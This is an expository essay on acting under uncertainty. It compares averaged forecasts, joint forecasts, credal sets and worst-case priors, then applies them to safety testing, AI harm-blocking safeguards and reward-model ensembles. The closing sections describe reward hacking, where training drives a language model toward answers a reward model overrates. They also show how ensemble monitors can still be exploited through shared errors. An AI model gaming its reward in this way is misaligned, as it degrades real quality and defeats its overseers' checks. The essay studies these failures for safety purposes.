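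Suppose each safe run earns $1,000 and a fire costs $200,000. The first run on its own has an expected loss of $1,010 in both situations. In the first situation, the company should never start the machine. In the second, it should try the machine once and stop if there is a fire, which gives an expected profit of $97,000 over the 100 runs. A company that considered only the 1% chance of fire on the first run would refuse to start the machine in both situations.

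The better plan relies on the company seeing the harm at once. If the damage appears only after the hundredth run, the company can't stop in time, and the expected loss is $101,000 in both situations. The second situation can even be more dangerous. Suppose an insurer covers one run on each of 100 identical machines and can pay for at most ten fires. Its chance of bankruptcy is 1% in the second situation and less than one in 100 million in the first.

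If exactly one of 100 fuses is faulty and nobody knows which, each has a 1% chance of failing, but using all of them makes a failure certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the limits for two events whose connection is unknown: the chance of at least one is no lower than the larger of their probabilities and no higher than their sum. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one of 100 events with a probability of 1% each can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

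A reported average of 1% therefore leaves out most of what the company needs to know. The past record of such averages wouldn't supply the rest, because all these kinds of forecast can be perfectly calibrated.

### The reply from expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theory recommends the action with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability. Its defenders can answer that the company should have asked for more than the probability for one run. The mixture that gives 1% for one run also gives a probability to every possible sequence of 100 runs. This joint forecast already includes the 63% and the 1%, and the plan to test once and stop follows from it without any special rule for caution.

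In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction with two forecasters who both give heads a probability of 2/3 on a single toss. One thinks the coin has that bias. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 probability that it is always heads and a 1/3 probability that it is always tails. The first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a chance of one in 59,049, and the second gives it one in three.

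They also describe a service that recommends two films to a customer of unknown taste. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the customer. Two others each have only a 50% chance, but every type of customer is almost certain to like one of them. Choosing films by their separate probabilities selects the first pair, which leaves about a 13% chance that the customer likes neither. Choosing by the joint forecast selects the second pair, which almost certainly includes a film the customer likes.

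Wen and colleagues prove that a good joint forecast is enough for a good decision. If the value of a decision lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the events forecast, acting on an approximate joint forecast loses at most √(2d) on average, where d is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of that forecast from the exact Bayesian one. For example, a divergence of 0.005 nats limits the average loss to 0.1.

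Averages of neural networks often fail to provide such a forecast. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Neural Testbed*, using artificial problems with two classes. A tuned ensemble was hardly better than one network, with an average divergence from the truth of 0.128 nats against 0.129 on single predictions, and 1.356 against 1.367 on ten predictions at once. Another ensemble, which added a different random function to each network to represent prior uncertainty, scored 0.129 on single predictions but 1.015 on ten. In a separate decision task, performance closely followed the quality of the joint predictions but was not significantly related to the quality of the single ones.

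This reply answers the problem of the two 1% situations if the forecaster's weights are sound. But the limit of √(2d) compares her decision with the best one under the Bayesian posterior, which may rest on a bad prior, and that is often the main worry when data are few.

### When an average lowers a justified alarm

Five engineers estimate the chance that an old pressure tank will burst this year. One has examined it, found a deep crack and gives a probability of 60%. The other four haven't seen the tank and give 1%, the usual rate for tanks of that age. The average is 12.8%. If a replacement costs $20,000 and a burst costs $100,000, the owner should replace the tank when the probability is above 20%, so an owner who relied on the average would keep it. If the engineer who examined the tank is right, keeping it has an expected cost of $60,000.

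Averaging log odds gives an even worse forecast, 2.7%, and extremizing would lower it further. The inspector had already taken the usual rate into account, so the other four estimates add no information and the right combined forecast is 60%.

The linear pool fails here because it weights people equally instead of by what they know. Bayes' rule would avoid the mistake if the data included the inspector's findings. But an owner who receives only five numbers can't tell whether the 60% comes from an inspection or from a nervous temperament.

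### Reporting the range

The simplest alternative is to report the lowest and highest probabilities along with the average. For the tank, the range is 1% to 60%, which would probably make the owner ask where the 60% came from. The two machines have the same average, but the lowest and highest probabilities are both 1% for the first machine, and 0% and 100% for the second.

Ranges are easy to produce and understand, but they don't account for the weights. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion can stretch the range to 100%, and adding hypotheses can never narrow it. A narrow range may also be misleading if the forecasters share an error. Even a reliable range doesn't settle whether the owner should keep the tank or replace it.

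### Sets of probabilities

A more developed approach represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. Isaac Levi called this a credal set, and Peter Walley built a general theory around the idea in 1991. The person updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, then works with the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives to an event.

One argument for using sets of probabilities is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so may someone who knows nothing about the coin. A set can represent the first person's belief as 0.5 alone and the second's as every value from 0 to 1.

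Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two forecasts differ in how they respond to new data. Under Laplace's rule, one more head moves the first forecast from 0.5 to about 0.505, and the second from 0.5 to 0.67. This reply is good when the forecaster will see more tosses before she acts. On a single bet, however, expected-utility theory treats the two coins alike. A *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) combines two old criticisms into this objection, that Bayesian choice leaves no role for the amount of evidence.

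Many people treat bets with known odds differently from bets with unknown odds. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

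Both choices follow from maximising the worst-case expected value. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on blue could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. A bet on "not red" has a 2/3 chance, while a bet on "not blue" might have only 1/3. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Those axioms may not be right, though, and people's choices in Ellsberg's problem may only reflect a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

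The same rule produces a gap between buying and selling prices. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a credal set for a draw from an urn as an interval for the probability of red. If that interval runs from 0.3 to 0.6, a worst-case reasoner will pay at most $30 for a ticket worth $100 on red, and will sell one for no less than $60.

### Objections to sets

At any price between $30 and $60, she does nothing. Critics call this paralysis, and it is worse for someone whose set includes every probability from 0 to 1, because she has no reason to prefer a bet on heads to one on tails. Supporters answer that being undecided is reasonable with so little evidence. That seems fair for bets, which people can decline, but the owner of the tank has to choose.

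Adam Elga raised a sharper objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and receives two offers, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet might have an expected loss of up to $10, so a person who judges them separately by the worst case will refuse both. Elga argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both. Chandler and others pointed out that some rules do, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. A person who plans for both offers together can also see the sure profit, so the outcome depends largely on whether she considers the decisions jointly, as it did with the machine.

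A forecaster who allows too wide a range of prior probabilities can also fail to learn from data. Suppose she draws a coin from a bag in which some coins land heads with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.8. If she allows the share of 0.8 coins to be anything from 0% to 100%, her probability of having drawn one will still range from 0% to 100% after any number of heads. If she limits the share to between 1% and 99%, five heads in a row narrow her range to between 91% and 99.999%.

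New information can even widen a set of probabilities. Roger White imagines a sentence about which you know nothing. He writes the sentence or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then hides which side is heads and tosses the coin. Before you look, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. If you then see the sentence face up, the coin landed heads if and only if the sentence is true, so the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see the denial. A worst-case reasoner who plans to bet on heads might therefore pay to avoid looking, which is a strange result for a theory of good decisions.

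### Worst-case priors in safety testing

Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a version of this approach called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that when testing has produced few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete one. The assessor therefore states only the prior beliefs she can defend, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the least confidence in the system.

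Suppose she is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of its weight on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After n uses without failure:

confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This gives her 96% confidence after 1,000 uses and 99.3% after 3,000. With this method she doesn't have to invent the rest of the prior, but the answer still depends on the 90%. If she could defend only 50%, her confidence after 1,000 uses would be 71%.

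*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a recent use of the method. A company deploys vehicles in stages, limiting the risk early on and relaxing the limits as safe driving raises the lower bound on future safety.

### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Another rule is to ignore hypotheses with very little weight and act on whichever of the rest gives the highest probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* as a way to block dangerous actions by AI systems. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives can't be lower than the correct member's.

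The difficulty is to drop the implausible theories without dropping the true one. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. They then use the following result, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight:

with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ × w

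This holds because, if the true hypothesis generates the data, the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average. The inverse therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, like the money of someone who makes fair bets. So if α is smaller than δ × w, the true hypothesis stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm in the set is then an upper limit on the true probability, for every action and at every time.

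The theorem requires exact posterior weights and a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a positive prior weight. If the truth is missing from the list, the limit can be too low, as when the list contains only rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but the true rate is 0.6. The forecaster also has to choose α without knowing w, since she doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

A second theorem, for independent observations from a fixed process, doesn't need α. It uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With enough observations, the probability of harm under this hypothesis eventually becomes an upper limit on the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, so it doesn't help someone who has only ten.

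### What the threshold costs

The worst-case rule's decision can change abruptly with the cutoff. In the second machine example, the flaw has a weight of 1%, so a simple cutoff at 0.5% blocks the first run and one at 2% allows it. The decision also depends on how the forecaster divides her hypotheses. If she splits the flaw into three versions with a third of a percent each, all of them fall below the 0.5% cutoff and the rule allows the run, even though the total chance of a flaw and the average both stay at 1%.

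False alarms also become more common as the list grows. Suppose an action is safe, but each plausible hypothesis has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving it a high probability of harm. The rule then blocks the action 5% of the time with one hypothesis, 40% with ten, and 92% with fifty.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The reward from each action depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps. One safeguard blocked actions whose average probability of harm was above a limit, and another applied the limit to the probability of harm under the worst plausible hypothesis.

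With a small α, the worst-case rule blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For the theorem to give a 95% guarantee in this test, α must be below about 0.00005. The test favoured averaging because the agent started with exactly the right prior, so it doesn't show how the two rules compare when the prior is wrong, which is when the worst-case rule should help most.

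The same test shows the danger of judging each action separately. Even a safeguard that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of explosion per step. If every action in a game has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93%.

### An agent that avoids the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier built a worst-case rule into an idealised AI agent, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of its posterior weight, then follows the plan whose lowest reward across those models is highest. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person, when the mentor might do much better or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

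Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true model. The constant c compares it with the prior weight of a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Both models fit the past equally well, so safe experience can't reduce the second model's weight relative to the true one's. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set and the agent avoids E.

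The proof assumes that the true model is on a countable list, that the list also includes the second model, and that real rewards never fall to zero. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/10, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.999995. With a β of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Letting the mentor act first can help, because the weight of the true model may rise before the agent takes over.

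Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its requests for help become rare. These are long-run results, so they don't limit the number of early requests. The agent can't be built for complex settings because the calculations are intractable. The safety theorem also applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so the same pessimism can discourage useful new actions. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

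*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to a common way of restraining AI systems, which is to penalise a system for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. If the imitation is a Bayesian mixture, spreading weight across hypotheses weakens the restraint. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of one in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person would behave in some strange way. A system that copies this behaviour diverges from the mixture by at most 6.9 nats in total, however long it continues, by the same inequality that limits a mixture's total loss. The paper instead proposes a pessimistic imitation, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. In an extreme case this rules out every action, so the system may keep needing human help.

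### From plausible theories back to an average

Bengio's later work applies these ideas to a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would predict the effects of other systems' actions without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a safeguard that estimates how likely an action is to violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but it could block harmless actions if the rule is vague enough.

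*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives a different kind of guarantee. The predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, and the safeguard withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above the odds of harm from staying silent. The main theorem limits the probability that training will produce a predictor that repeatedly underestimates harm. It assumes that such predictors are rare among those with similar training scores and that training doesn't strongly favour them.

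The theorem measures safety by the posterior, an average over hypotheses, while the 2024 result bounded harm under the true hypothesis. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers, so a predictor could satisfy the theorem and still miss a hazard about which there are few data. LawZero, the organisation behind Scientist AI, likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

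### Mean and worst-case scores for AI answers

Developers face a simpler version of this choice when they train language models. A reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If the reward model overrates some answers, training may push the language model towards those answers, so that scores keep rising while quality falls.

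*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares ways of combining several reward models, including taking their mean score and taking their lowest. Suppose five models all give a good answer 6 points. Four give a bad answer 5, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 15. The bad answer then has a higher mean than the good one, 7 to 6, but a lower minimum, 5 to 6. Using the minimum protects against overestimates as long as at least one model doesn't make them. But if one model wrongly gives an excellent answer 2 points, the minimum can rank that answer below a mediocre one.

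In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), training against a single reward model first raised and then lowered the score from a larger model that stood in for real quality. An ensemble of three reward models reduced this problem, as did a version that needed less computation because its three scorers shared most of one network. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in an ensemble for a method that learns from human preferences without a separate reward model.

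But taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model scores the bad answer low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles resist exploitation better when their members are trained differently from the start of pretraining, and not only in the final stage. Even these ensembles can be exploited, because all their members share some mistakes. If all five models give a bad answer 15 points, the mean and the minimum are both 15.
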